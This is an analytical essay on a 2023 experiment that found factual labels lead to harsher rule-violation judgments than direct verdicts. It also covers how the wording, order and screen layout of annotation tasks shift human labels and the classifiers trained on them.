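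Mistakes in 4% of answers would produce almost the whole gap for clothing and comments, and mistakes in 10% would do the same for meals and pets. But these figures assume that none of the items really has a banned feature. The team picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, and when an item is a clear violation, wrong ticks add almost nothing to the gap. If half the meals were clear violations, the other half would need a gap of about 30 points to produce an average of 15. That would require mistakes in about 22% of answers, which seems high for annotators who had passed attention checks. Carelessness could therefore explain much of the smaller gaps, but probably only part of the larger ones.

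One possible reply is that the factual question makes people report each feature more often, and the "any feature" rule then magnifies the difference. People in the factual group reported 11 of the 12 features more often. Accumulated mistakes cannot explain this, because mistakes accumulate only when the program combines the three answers. If people wrongly tick each feature 10% of the time in one group and 5% in the other, the resulting violation rates are 27.1% and 14.3%, so a gap of 5 points per feature becomes a gap of almost 13.

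But the people who judged violations marked the features after their verdict, as reasons for it, which weakens the reply. Suppose each group has 100 people judging a dog with no banned features. In the factual group, 10 people wrongly tick each of the three features. In the other group, 10 people wrongly find a violation. If each of them marks one reason, and the reasons are spread evenly, each feature gets about three ticks. The other 90 people mark nothing, because a tick would contradict their verdict. Each feature is therefore ticked more often in the factual group, even though both groups make mistakes at the same rate.

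Something similar could happen with real violations. A person who has rejected an outfit because of a short skirt has already justified the verdict, and may not consider whether skin exposure is also high. As a result, they may report the skirt but not the skin exposure.

The check on question order restores some support for the reply. When annotators marked the features before giving a verdict, they had no earlier answer to defend, and mistaken ticks could have led them to find more violations. The team found no significant increase. However, this check compared verdicts, and an annotator can tick a feature by mistake and then still give a sensible verdict. It would be more useful to count the violations that the "any feature" rule produces from those ticks.

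All four codes in the experiment had three features, and combining the answers about them probably inflated the gap to some extent. The feature results cannot show by how much. A rule with only one feature would be a cleaner test because there would be nothing to combine. One group would answer "Is the skirt short?" and the other "Does the skirt break the rule against short skirts?"

### From labels to models

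To see whether the gap also appears in trained models, the team trained one set of models on factual labels and another on normative labels. They used ResNet-50 for the photographs and ALBERT, a small language model, for the comments. Each model predicted the violation and the three features together. The team tested all the models on items held back from training, using the normative labels as the correct answers.

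Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and had a higher false-positive rate than models trained on direct verdicts in all four settings. The differences were larger for items that divided people's verdicts. Suppose 40% of people say that a dog breaks the pet code, but 55% give factual answers that imply it does. Only the model trained on factual labels will tend to score similar dogs above a threshold of 0.5.

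The results for comments were less stable than the rest. Accuracy varied considerably between training runs, and for some models the difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another.

Balagopalan and colleagues found that switching from normative to factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. The loss was also similar to that from removing 50% to 95% of the training and validation data, which would leave about 70 to 700 of the roughly 1,400 items in each setting.

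The comparison with lost data sounds more dramatic than it is, because both models had already learned from much larger collections and may have needed few extra examples. The comparison with label noise understates one part of the problem. Random noise can cause errors in either direction, whereas factual labels mostly push a model towards finding violations. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore make very different numbers of false accusations.

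For comments, the team also compared the effect of better labels with that of a larger model. Replacing ALBERT with BERT, a larger language model, raised accuracy by 2.12% when both were trained on factual labels. Training ALBERT on normative labels instead of factual ones raised accuracy by 5.54%. On contested comments, the gains were 0.96% and 6.42%, respectively.

This comparison is less reliable than it looks from the figures. The advantage of normative labels was not statistically significant once the team corrected for the number of tests it ran, and ALBERT sometimes beat BERT, depending on the random numbers used to start training. One can reasonably conclude that the choice of label can matter as much as the choice between two such models, but not that it matters two or three times as much.

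All the models were small even for their time, and they are tiny by the standards of 2026. ResNet-50 dates from 2016 and ALBERT from 2020. The exact losses may not carry over to newer models, but a better model would not necessarily remove the problem. If its training labels are too harsh, it could learn to reproduce that harshness more faithfully. The experiment did not test language models that read the rule and give a verdict without any training labels.

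The test's design also favoured the models trained on normative labels, because the correct answers were normative labels collected in the same way. Had the team used factual labels as the correct answers, the ranking might well have been reversed. The design is reasonable if the aim is to match people's verdicts, as it was here, but the lower accuracy of the factual models doesn't show that they were mistaken about the dogs or the meals.

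When the team tested models trained on factual labels on a large existing collection of similar comments, the models again tended to predict more violations. The team also checked whether the choice of labels affected some groups more than others. It changed the predicted violation rate by 13.48% for comments that mentioned men and 14.55% for those that mentioned women. The team calls this analysis preliminary, and a difference of about one point is too small to conclude much from.

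Some public claims about the experiment went further than its results. Marzyeh Ghassemi, its senior author, told Zewe that systems trained on the wrong kind of data would produce "extremely harsh moderations". The average gap for comments, the only setting involving online moderation, was under 8 points. Zewe also suggests that the effect could lead to higher bail or longer sentences if courts used such a model to predict reoffending. But models that predict reoffending usually learn from arrest records, not from annotators who tick features, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

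### How far the results can be generalised

All the annotators came from Mechanical Turk, and their answers had no consequences for anyone they judged. A teacher who has to send a pupil home, or a moderator whose manager reviews every decision, might have a different threshold. Zewe reports that the team wanted to repeat the study with experts such as doctors and lawyers. Professional training could narrow the gap by teaching people to apply a rule literally, or widen it by making them more aware of how a verdict affects someone.

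The rules were also invented, and some of them are odd. The meal policy, read literally, bans a bowl of plain rice because it has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. An annotator who knows the policy may hesitate to call the rice unfit for a school, while someone asked only about vegetables has no reason to hesitate. Schools would probably rewrite such a rule soon, and some of the gap for meals might disappear under a more sensible policy.

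The team chose the items by hand, looking for cases in which at least one banned feature was arguably present, and acknowledges that the sample is not representative. A real forum contains many harmless comments on which both questions would produce the same answer, so the average gap there would probably be smaller. The team also selected items in batches during the labelling, with the aim of measuring differences between the two procedures, and could have favoured, even unconsciously, items that bring out a difference.

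Another weakness is that the team did not randomly assign each worker to a group. They released batches of work for one group after another, and barred anyone who had worked in one group from joining the others for that setting. For meals, they released most batches of 200 pictures for the different groups within a day or two of each other. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the timing doesn't matter, because neither the features of a meal nor the judgment depends on the day. That addresses the timing, but people on Mechanical Turk also choose their own tasks, and the longer, slightly better-paid verdict task may have attracted somewhat different workers.

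This matters because each group had far fewer people than labels. The 40,000 factual judgments about meals came from 241 people, who labelled 166 meals each on average. If a few prolific annotators in that group were unusually strict, they would have raised the factual labels for hundreds of meals. Statistical tests that treat the 2,000 items as independent do not account for this.

A rough calculation shows how large a gap could arise by chance from differences between annotators. Suppose individual annotators' violation rates typically differ from the average by 20 points, and the work is spread unevenly enough that each group is statistically equivalent to about 60 people with equal workloads. Two groups answering the same question would then typically differ by about 4 points. A gap of 15 to 20 points is far too large to explain this way, but a gap of under 8 points is less certain to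 be real. The gap went in the same direction in all four settings, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Despite these weaknesses, there is strong evidence that people in this experiment found more violations through factual answers than through direct verdicts, at least for meals and pets. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how large the difference would be on a real platform or in a real school.

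### Replications and later work

The experiment was published in May 2023, and no replication seems to have appeared as of early December 2026. There is also little published criticism of its method. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* quotes outside researchers on automated decisions in general, but only members of the research team comment on the experiment itself.

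Some later work builds on the result. Zhang, Lee and Chen (2023), in *Leveraging Contextual Counterfactuals Toward Belief Calibration*, cite it to support the idea that people adjust their judgments to the consequences they imagine. Their experiment uses credit data and does not repeat the comparison. They also write that people label more leniently when told that their labels will lead to more severe punishments. The original experiment did not compare mild consequences with severe ones. Its four codes mention no punishments, although the forum guidelines say that an offending comment may not remain on the site.

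In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) ran preregistered experiments and found limited public demand for moderating toxic speech. This fits the idea that people can recognise a feature without wanting anyone to act on it. But whether a platform should remove a post is a different question from whether the post breaks one of the platform's existing rules.

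*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) comes closer, with both toxicity ratings and removal decisions for the same comments, from about five people per comment. It uses them to study how well moderation protects different demographic groups. A toxicity rating also does not imply removal the way a large dog implies a violation of the pet code, so a gap between the ratings and the decisions would not show that anyone had reasoned inconsistently.

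*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) asks six language models which social group gets an outcome, such as one in the criminal justice system (a descriptive question), and which group should get it (a normative question). An automated judge labelled the models' answers, and people's only role in the study was to check those labels.

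## Why people find fewer violations than their factual answers imply

Part of the gap that Balagopalan and colleagues measured probably arises because a program that counts any ticked feature as a violation also counts every mistaken tick. The rest needs a psychological explanation, and there are at least four. People may fear a false accusation more than a missed violation. They may read a word such as "short" differently once they know the setting, or excuse cases that do no harm. They may also adjust their view of the facts to suit a verdict they already favour. Researchers have found evidence of such effects in other tasks, but nobody has shown how much each one contributed to the leniency in judging outfits, meals, dogs and comments.

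### Unequal costs of error

Suppose an annotator thinks a skirt is 60% likely to count as short. If asked only whether the skirt is short, "yes" is the better answer because it is more likely to be right. If asked whether the pupil broke the dress code, the same annotator may also consider how a wrong answer would affect the pupil.

Decision theory turns this into a formula for the verdict threshold. Let *p* be the probability of a violation, C_false the cost of a false accusation and C_miss the cost of missing a real violation. Someone who answers "violation" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of that answer is (1 − *p*) × C_false. The expected cost of "no violation" is *p* × C_miss. "Violation" is the cheaper answer when

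*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides, and then dividing by the sum of the two costs, gives

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so an annotator who is 60% sure that the skirt breaks the rule finds a violation. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, and the same annotator finds no violation. Accusing the pupil would then have an expected loss of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, compared with 0.6 × 1, or 0.6, for letting the skirt pass.

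Small differences in threshold can change a label substantially. Suppose annotators answer yes to the factual question when they are more than 50% sure that the skirt is short, and to the normative question when they are more than 75% sure. If 12 of 20 annotators pass the first threshold but only 4 pass the second, the factual label is 60% and the normative label is 20%, even though the annotators' beliefs about the skirt are the same in both cases. Annotators who are nearly certain either way give the same answer to both questions, so the gap should be largest for close calls. It generally was, although a vague word would produce the same pattern.

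Balagopalan and colleagues favour this explanation. They suggest that annotators give the benefit of the doubt because a mistaken verdict may harm another person, while a factual mistake only misdescribes the world. This is their interpretation, and they did not measure annotators' beliefs or the harm from mistakes. It also doesn't fit well with one of their results. The gap was much larger for meals, where a wrong rejection hurts hardly anyone, than for clothing or comments, where the verdict is about a person.

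When any one of several features is enough for a violation, careful reasoners can even find more violations than their factual answers imply. An annotator who is 40% sure that a skirt is short and 40% sure that skin exposure is high will answer "no" to both factual questions, so the program records no violation. But if the two doubts are independent, the chance that at least one feature is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. The annotator would then find a violation at a threshold of 0.5, though not at 0.75. For verdicts to be more lenient overall, this effect would have to be outweighed by people treating a wrongly found violation as worse than a missed one.

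The best evidence that people raise their threshold before condemning someone comes from courts. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, asked judges, people on jury duty and students how probable guilt would have to be before they convicted. They also asked about civil cases, in which the law requires only that a claim is more likely true than not. The formula converts each median answer into the number of misses that would be as bad as one false finding:

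| | Judges | Jurors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability needed in a criminal case | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Implied cost of a false finding, in misses | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Probability needed in a civil case | 54% | 75% | 74% |
| Implied cost of a false finding, in misses | 1.2 | 3 | 2.8 |

The civil figures are more relevant to labelling. Judges put the threshold close to a half, as the law does, but jurors and students wanted about 75%, even though the civil standard of proof treats the two errors as roughly equal. Ordinary annotators might also set a high threshold for finding that a dress code was violated. The jurors' threshold also rose with the seriousness of the crime, from a median of 75% for petty larceny to 95% for murder.

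People may not apply the thresholds they say they use. Before deliberating, the jurors in Simon and Mahan's study who voted to convict put the probability of guilt at 68% or 78% on average, depending on which question came first. Both figures are below the 86% that the typical juror claimed to need.

Some lawyers still want to use explicit numbers. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2018), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, urge courts to give jurors a numerical threshold. They also collect judges' versions of Blackstone's ratio, the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treating a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, describe an appeal in Washington, DC, in which the court reversed a guilty finding based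 only on eyewitness testimony. The majority considered a certainty of "seven or eight" too low, partly because of Simon and Mahan's figures for judges.

If annotators find fewer violations because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed violation, a school should tell them what will happen to a pupil who is found to have broken a rule. Annotators who imagine a suspension will require more certainty than those who imagine a mild warning. The school could instead ask annotators how likely a violation is and apply its own threshold. It would then decide openly how much weight to give false accusations, rather than leaving each annotator to guess.

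### What "short" means in a particular setting

"Short" and "large" have no fixed meaning. A dog can be large compared with other dogs, or large for a one-room flat, and an annotator who doesn't know about the flat has to pick a comparison.

Knowing the setting may explain some of the disagreement, but it should often lead people to find more violations, not fewer. A spaniel is not large for a dog but may be large for a small flat, and a skirt that nobody would notice at a party may look short in an office. For some meals, the setting could explain why people find fewer violations. A breakfast cereal may be high in sugar compared with food in general but ordinary compared with other school breakfasts.

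Telling annotators the setting also did not significantly change their factual answers about meals and dogs, where the gaps were largest. This explanation is harder to rule out for clothing and comments.

A developer can easily deal with this problem by stating the comparison ("short for a school") or replacing the word with a measurement, such as a hem above mid-thigh. The rule and the factual question should use the same definition, because a measurement in only one of them would create a new gap between people's factual answers and the violations they find.

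A subtler version of the explanation is harder to rule out. Someone reading a pet code may take "large" to mean "too large to live here", and the annotators who knew only the setting never saw the code. Annotators who read "large" this way are considering the purpose of the ban as well as the dog's size.

### The purpose of a rule

Experimental jurisprudence uses surveys and experiments to study how people understand legal ideas. Its researchers often separate a rule's text from its purpose by writing four cases, one that breaks only the text, one that defeats only the purpose, one that does both and one that does neither. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog breaks the text of this rule but does not defeat its purpose. A badly behaved pet monkey defeats the purpose without breaking the text.

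Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, used this design in six experiments with 2,473 people. In the fourth, 359 online participants answered "yes" or "no" to whether someone had violated a rule. Some had to answer within four seconds. Others had to wait at least 15 seconds, could reread the case and wrote a short explanation. The percentages below combine eight rules, including the one about dogs:

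| Example under the no-dogs rule | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose | "Violation" after a delay | "Violation" under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unruly pet dog | Yes | Yes | 96% | 94% |
| Guide dog | Yes | No | 67% | 52% |
| Pet monkey | No | Yes | 26% | 43% |
| Colleagues having dinner | No | No | 6% | 7% |

A third of the people who had time to think found no violation in cases like the guide dog, even though a guide dog is clearly a dog. They may think one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but that cannot easily explain this result, because the banned feature is almost certainly present. A rule's purpose can therefore create a gap between people's factual answers and their judgments about violations in clear cases as well as close ones.

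It can also make verdicts harsher. Suppose a labelling job contains 50 cases like the guide dog and 10 like the monkey. Applying the text mechanically gives 50 violations, but people answering at the delayed rates would find about 36. With 10 guide dogs and 50 monkeys, applying the text gives 10 violations and people would find about 20. Balagopalan and colleagues chose items in which a banned feature was arguably present, so their collections probably contained many more cases like the guide dog than like the monkey. That would lead people to find fewer violations than the text implies, which is the direction of the gap they found.

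How much weight people give to a rule-maker's purpose depends partly on whether they find that purpose moral. In their first experiment, Flanagan and colleagues gave 127 students in Ireland rules with either decent or immoral purposes. A speed limit, for example, was either for road safety or for a king's amusement at his subjects' expense. Participants rated their agreement that someone had broken the rule from 1 to 7. When the person kept to the text but defeated a decent purpose, the average was 3.96, compared with 1.62 when the person respected both. Defeating an immoral purpose made little difference (2.30 versus 1.83). An annotator who thinks a dress code exists to shame girls might therefore apply it differently from one who thinks it keeps pupils safe in a workshop, though nobody has tested this.

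Bad behaviour that is irrelevant to the rule also affects people's judgments. In the second experiment, cases that broke only the text of a rule scored 2.60 when the person was otherwise blameless and 4.37 when the person had done something else wrong. In the restaurant case, the other wrong was carrying the dog in an uncomfortable carrier after an operation.

People might have given these answers to say politely that a blameless person should go unpunished. To test this, Flanagan and colleagues ran a third experiment in which 213 people could record their moral opinions separately. The difference for text-only cases shrank to 0.68 points (4.06 versus 4.74) but remained significant. The participants and questions had also changed, so it is unclear how much of the original difference came from people answering "no violation" to mean that the person should not be punished.

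The effect was stronger when people could easily guess the purpose. In another experiment, a rule against phones in class had either an obvious purpose (making pupils pay attention) or an obscure one (reducing envy over accessories). On a four-point scale, text-only cases averaged about 2.6 when the purpose was obvious and about 3.3 when it was obscure. It made no difference whether the person in the story knew the purpose. Obvious purposes may help explain the large gaps for meals and pets, since most people can guess why a school restricts fried food or a landlord restricts large dogs.

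*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) mainly tests language models, but it also reports answers from 115 people. A rule's text and its purpose both affected these people's judgments, including in newly written cases with a service dog and a squawking parrot. The human result is therefore fairly secure for short stories of this kind, but applying it to the dress-code experiment is still conjecture. The stories state the rule's purpose explicitly and make it obvious whether an act defeats it, whereas Balagopalan and colleagues' annotators saw a photograph or comment and a short code.

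Before collecting labels, a developer has to decide whether the system should excuse the guide dog. If it should, annotators need to know the rule's purpose and give a direct verdict. If it should not, the developer can ask them to apply the wording even where the result seems pointless, and should give them time to think. Time pressure cut the share who found a violation in text-only cases from 67% to 52%, which is a concern on a marketplace where annotators earn more by working faster. The developer could also ask separately whether anyone should act on the violation, which would give annotators another place to express leniency.

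### Facts that shift towards a verdict

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) tested whether people's conclusions affect their view of the facts, as well as the reverse. They asked 54 students for their views on several general points, such as whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. The students then judged a fictional libel case that depended on those points. A software company called Quest was suing an investor called Smith over a pessimistic message he had posted online, which it blamed for its collapse. After giving a verdict, the students rated the same points again.

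The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 sided with Quest and 22 with Smith. The two groups had held similar views before reading about the case. On a scale from −5 to 5, where higher numbers favoured Quest, those who later sided with Quest averaged 0.37 and those who later sided with Smith averaged −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Students who had mildly accepted both the newspaper and the telephone comparison now accepted the one that suited their verdict and rejected the other. Three-quarters of the students gave one of the two highest confidence ratings, although the group had split almost evenly.

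Holyoak and Simon tested whether the students were only rationalising a decision they had already made. They told one group to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and had them rate the points in the meantime. Most of the shift had already happened by the time of these ratings. However, these students had just stated which side they were leaning towards, so they had already made some commitment. Six of the 30 later changed their minds, which suggests that the leaning was not a firm verdict.

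In another experiment, summarised by Simon et al. (2004), Holyoak and Simon changed one piece of information in the case. More people decided for the side the change favoured, and their views on barely related points moved in the same direction. If annotators behave like this, they may also see an aggressive-looking dog as larger and less well groomed.

This could explain why annotators who find no violation in an outfit also report fewer banned features. It cannot by itself explain why more annotators find no violation, because people's view of the facts shifts towards whichever verdict they favour. Someone leaning towards a violation should see more skin and a shorter skirt. Something else, such as one kind of mistake seeming worse than the other, would first have to lead people to favour "no violation" in most doubtful cases.

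Balagopalan and colleagues reject this explanation because their rules were simple, annotators gave verdicts and reasons on a single screen, and asking for the features first made no significant difference. The simple task is a good reason to expect a smaller effect than in a long libel case. The order check is less persuasive. Annotators who answered about the features first had still read the code and knew they were judging violations, so they could have begun to form a verdict before they were asked for one.

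Simon and Mahan found an order effect they had not predicted. They played a recorded homicide trial to 69 jurors and 88 students. About half gave a verdict straight away, and the others first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. Among jurors, 38% of those who estimated first voted guilty, compared with 51% of the others. Among students, the figures were 9% and 20%. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, so chance could plausibly account for the difference. Simon and Mahan suggest that putting a number on their belief makes people more cautious. If so, a developer who asks annotators for a probability before a verdict may get more lenient verdicts.

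A developer who wants factual answers unaffected by whether people think the rule was broken should not show them the rule, as in the factual route, or should have different people answer the two kinds of question. The drawback is that the answers then describe how people see a skirt when they aren't deciding whether it breaks a rule.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

All four mechanisms could operate at once, and a single average gap cannot separate them. Fairly small changes to the original experiment would help:

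| Explanation | Possible experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | Tell some annotators that a violation leads to a reminder and others that it leads to eviction | Fewer violations with eviction, mainly in close calls |
| Meaning of a vague word | Ask whether a dog is "large for a small flat" | Factual answers move to the level of the verdicts |
| Purpose of the rule | Include harmless items that plainly have a banned feature, such as a smart shirt with a tiny logo | Many acquittals, though everyone reports the feature |
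| Facts shifting towards a verdict | Tell some annotators that the dog once bit a neighbour, then ask about its size | The same dog seems larger |

### Whether facts should come first

None of this shows whether the verdicts or the factual answers are the better judgments. Courts also have to choose between asking jurors for an overall judgment and asking them for findings of fact. In most American criminal trials, jurors return a general verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty". With a special verdict, which American courts use in some civil cases, the jury answers questions of fact and the judge applies the law to the answers. The program that turns ticked answers about skirts and skin into violations does the same job as that judge.

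*Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) shows why jurors might want the help. The jury in the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, who ran a blood-testing company, heard more than thirty witnesses and received nearly forty pages of instructions. The verdict form gave no guidance on how to decide, so the jurors photocopied a worksheet one of them had made that listed what each charge required.

Asking jurors to decide the facts first makes it harder to convict someone without checking every part of the charge, and it shows an appeal court where the jury may have gone wrong. It may also make decisions less emotional. *Diverging Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu in which giving reasons before a decision substantially reduced the influence of mock judges' emotions, while giving them afterwards did not. In Sood's survey of more than 1,600 people, most groups, including defence lawyers and members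 of the public, on average supported special verdicts in criminal trials. Only prosecutors and judges preferred the general verdict.

Criminal courts have resisted special verdicts because they could limit a jury's independence, including its power to acquit someone who is guilty under a law it considers unjust. Another objection comes from research by Pennington and Hastie, reviewed in *Diverging Decisions*, which suggests that jurors understand a trial by building a story. Mock jurors made decisions more in line with the evidence when they heard it as a story than when it was sorted by legal issue. Balagopalan and colleagues add that the US Supreme Court votes on the outcome before a justice writes the reasons, and that many officials give no reasons unless someone challenges a decision. They regard it as an open question whether the decision or the reasons should come first.

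Experiments show that the format can change the result, but not always in the direction seen with the dress code. *Diverging Decisions* reports one in which 267 people read about a maid who sued her former employer for defamation. In the special-verdict group, 71 people answered four questions, and the maid won only if all four answers were in her favour. Only 35 of them (49%) agreed that the employer had acted with malice or recklessness, so at most 35 found for her. In the other groups, at least 141 of the 196 people (72%) found for her.

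Here the factual questions led to fewer findings against the accused, whereas in the dress-code experiment they led to more. This is probably because a single "yes" is enough to break the dress code, while a defamation claim fails unless every answer supports it. Each extra question therefore makes a finding of a dress-code violation more likely and a finding of defamation less likely. A developer should check how a rule combines its features before assuming that factual labels will be too harsh.

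Some people in the same experiment wrote down legal and factual reasons before giving their own verdict. They still found for the maid significantly more often than the special-verdict group did, so thinking about the facts first did not have the same effect as using a formula for the final step.

*Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"*, an article on special verdicts in criminal trials, describes a mock civil trial in which the verdict format did not affect the outcome. The researchers suspected this was because jurors could easily see what each answer would lead to. Annotators who answer factual questions without seeing the rule cannot choose their answers to reach a particular result in this way.

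These experiments show which question format is more lenient, but they can't show which is more accurate because the invented cases have no agreed right answer. The argument for asking about facts first is strongest when a rule's wording covers nearly everything its writers care about and the main danger is prejudice or carelessness. It is weak when the writers rely on common sense for exceptions, such as allowing guide dogs where dogs are banned. A school that is unsure which kind of rule it has written could show a sample of outfits to annotators who know the dress code, ask for both the features and a verdict, and read the cases where the verdict differs from what the features imply. Some of these will be mistakes, and others will be exceptions that the school forgot to write down.

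## How wording, examples, order and screen layout change human labels

A school that asks annotators whether outfits break its dress code still has to word the question, choose examples, lay out the screen and order the photographs. These choices can change how many outfits people say break the code, even though the code itself stays the same. In experiments on hate speech labelling, similar choices changed the share of posts given a label by several percentage points, and in one case by 18.

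### What survey research predicts

Long before anyone trained a classifier, pollsters found that wording can change people's answers. In a study published in 1941, Rugg asked some people whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should "forbid" them. According to a textbook figure from Macmillan, far more people answered "no" to allowing the speeches than "yes" to forbidding them, although the two answers amount to the same policy.

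*Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which reports four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the difference to people who don't care much either way. Suppose 30 people in 100 want the speeches allowed, 30 want them forbidden and 40 are indifferent. If the indifferent people say "no" to whichever question they get, 70 people would refuse to allow the speeches but only 30 would forbid them. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes the difference more to the answer options. It argues that people with similar attitudes translate them into "yes" or "no" differently depending on the verb, and that both questions are equally valid.

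An annotator with no strong view of a hemline might likewise answer "no" to both "Does this outfit violate the code?" and "Does it comply?" Balagopalan and colleagues swapped the wording this way on part of their data and found no significant difference. Their annotators were applying a written code, which may have left less room for indifference than a question about free speech.

Survey respondents also satisfice, settling for an answer that is good enough instead of weighing every option. Some give wrong answers to shorten the survey, such as "no" when "yes" would bring up more questions. A labelling form that asks for reasons only after "violation" similarly lets annotators finish sooner by finding nothing wrong. The dress-code experiment may have had a mild version of this problem, since annotators who found a violation then marked the features that justified it. A school can avoid it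 by making both verdicts take the same number of clicks.

### Which question comes first

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, tested some of these ideas on hate speech. According to the team's slides, Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, 1,007 people each labelled 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. One version offered all three categories at once. The other two split the choice into a pair of questions and asked the second only after a particular answer to the first. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the results:

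| Version | Hate speech | Offensive language | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the category that best applies | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first; offensive language only after "no" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first; hate speech only after "yes" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

Asking about hate speech first produced more hate speech labels, but asking about offensive language first did not produce more offensive language labels. These results fit better with annotators saving effort than with them just saying "yes" more often to the first question. In the second version, annotators were done with a tweet if they answered "yes" to hate speech, and hate speech labels went up. In the third, they were done if they answered "no" to offensive language, and more tweets ended up with no label. Nobody tested this explanation directly, and with only 20 tweets, the percentages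 could be quite different for another set.

The six groups in this experiment also differed in whether they could answer "don't know". In *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), a dissertation that reviews research on labelling, Beck considers the value of that option unclear. It spares people from choosing a label they don't believe in, but also lets them avoid choosing whenever they are slightly unsure.

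### Five layouts and the models trained on them

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment that traced the effect from the labels into trained models. They took 3,000 tweets from an existing hate speech collection, chosen to vary in how much the original annotators had disagreed. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a marketplace for online studies, and randomly assigned them to five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each tweet was labelled by three people in each layout.

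| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

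The tweets and definitions were the same throughout, so changing the layout moved each label's rate by up to about seven percentage points. With around 9,000 answers per question in each layout, gaps that large are very unlikely to be chance. Some of the smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report a highly significant difference in hate speech labels between the two layouts with two screens per tweet, but the difference was 1.4 points. That is only about two standard errors even if every answer is independent, and answers from the same person are not independent.

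The one-screen layout produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. People may have ticked one box and moved on without considering the other, or seeing the two labels side by side may have made them think harder about the distinction. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and the team regrets not including a version with the buttons in reverse order.

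People who went through their tweets twice applied fewer labels the second time. They labelled 59.0% of tweets as offensive language when that label came first and 54.4% when it came second. For hate speech, the rate fell from 33.5% to 31.8%. Fatigue is a plausible reason. A later analysis in Beck's dissertation also found that people became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as a job went on.

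The team then trained separate models on the labels from each layout. The main ones used BERT, a language model, and were trained on 2,250 tweets and tested on the other 750, with results averaged over ten training runs. The team measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of offensive tweets and the share of inoffensive tweets that a model labels correctly. Against test labels pooled from all five layouts, the models trained on one-screen labels scored 0.772 for offensive language, while the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704.

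Kern and colleagues found that models did no better on test labels from the layout they were trained on than on test labels from other layouts. Some layouts produced test labels that were harder for every model to match. One-screen labels were hard to match for offensive language but easy for hate speech, whichever layout had supplied the training labels. A developer who tests on labels from only one layout can therefore get a high or low score for reasons that have little to do with the model.

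### Why layout differs from the choice of question

Mismatched labels did matter in the dress-code experiment, where models trained on factual labels did worse at predicting verdicts. A verdict on a dog answers a different question from factual labels about its size, grooming and temper. Every layout in Kern and colleagues' experiment, however, asked whether a tweet contained hate speech or offensive language, under the same definitions, so the two findings are compatible. The layout changed how readily people said "yes", but the models still learned to identify offensive tweets in much the same way. Predictions from models trained on the four layouts that used more than one screen agreed closely, at 0.86 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa.

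The size of the shift also matters. If 70% of people call a tweet offensive in one layout and 63% in another, the majority label is the same. The gaps for meals and dogs were at least twice as large, which changes the majority label for many more items. The gap for comments was about the size of the layout effect, and the comment models had the least stable results. The contrast may therefore be partly due to the size of the shift, and not only to the kind of question.

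Balanced accuracy could also have hidden a difference in how readily the models flag tweets. It averages accuracy on tweets that should be flagged with accuracy on tweets that should not, so a model that flags more tweets can gain as much on the first as it loses on the second. Kern and colleagues do not report how many tweets each model flagged.

The remedies also differ. There is no reason to prefer the judgments people give on two screens to those they give on one, so a developer can collect labels under several layouts, as Kern and colleagues suggest, to keep the quirks of any one layout from dominating. Mixing factual questions with requests for verdicts would not help in the same way, because the system has to give verdicts.

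*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) puts the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models under 12 task designs.

### The order of the items

The largest effect in this line of research comes from the tweets people had already seen. In the 2022 experiment, people labelled 51% of a middling group of tweets as hate speech if they had started with less hateful ones, and 33% if they had started with more hateful ones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, because the middling tweets seem milder after more hateful ones. The slides present this as "some evidence" and don't give the number of tweets or people involved, so the 18-point difference is less certain than the results on layout.

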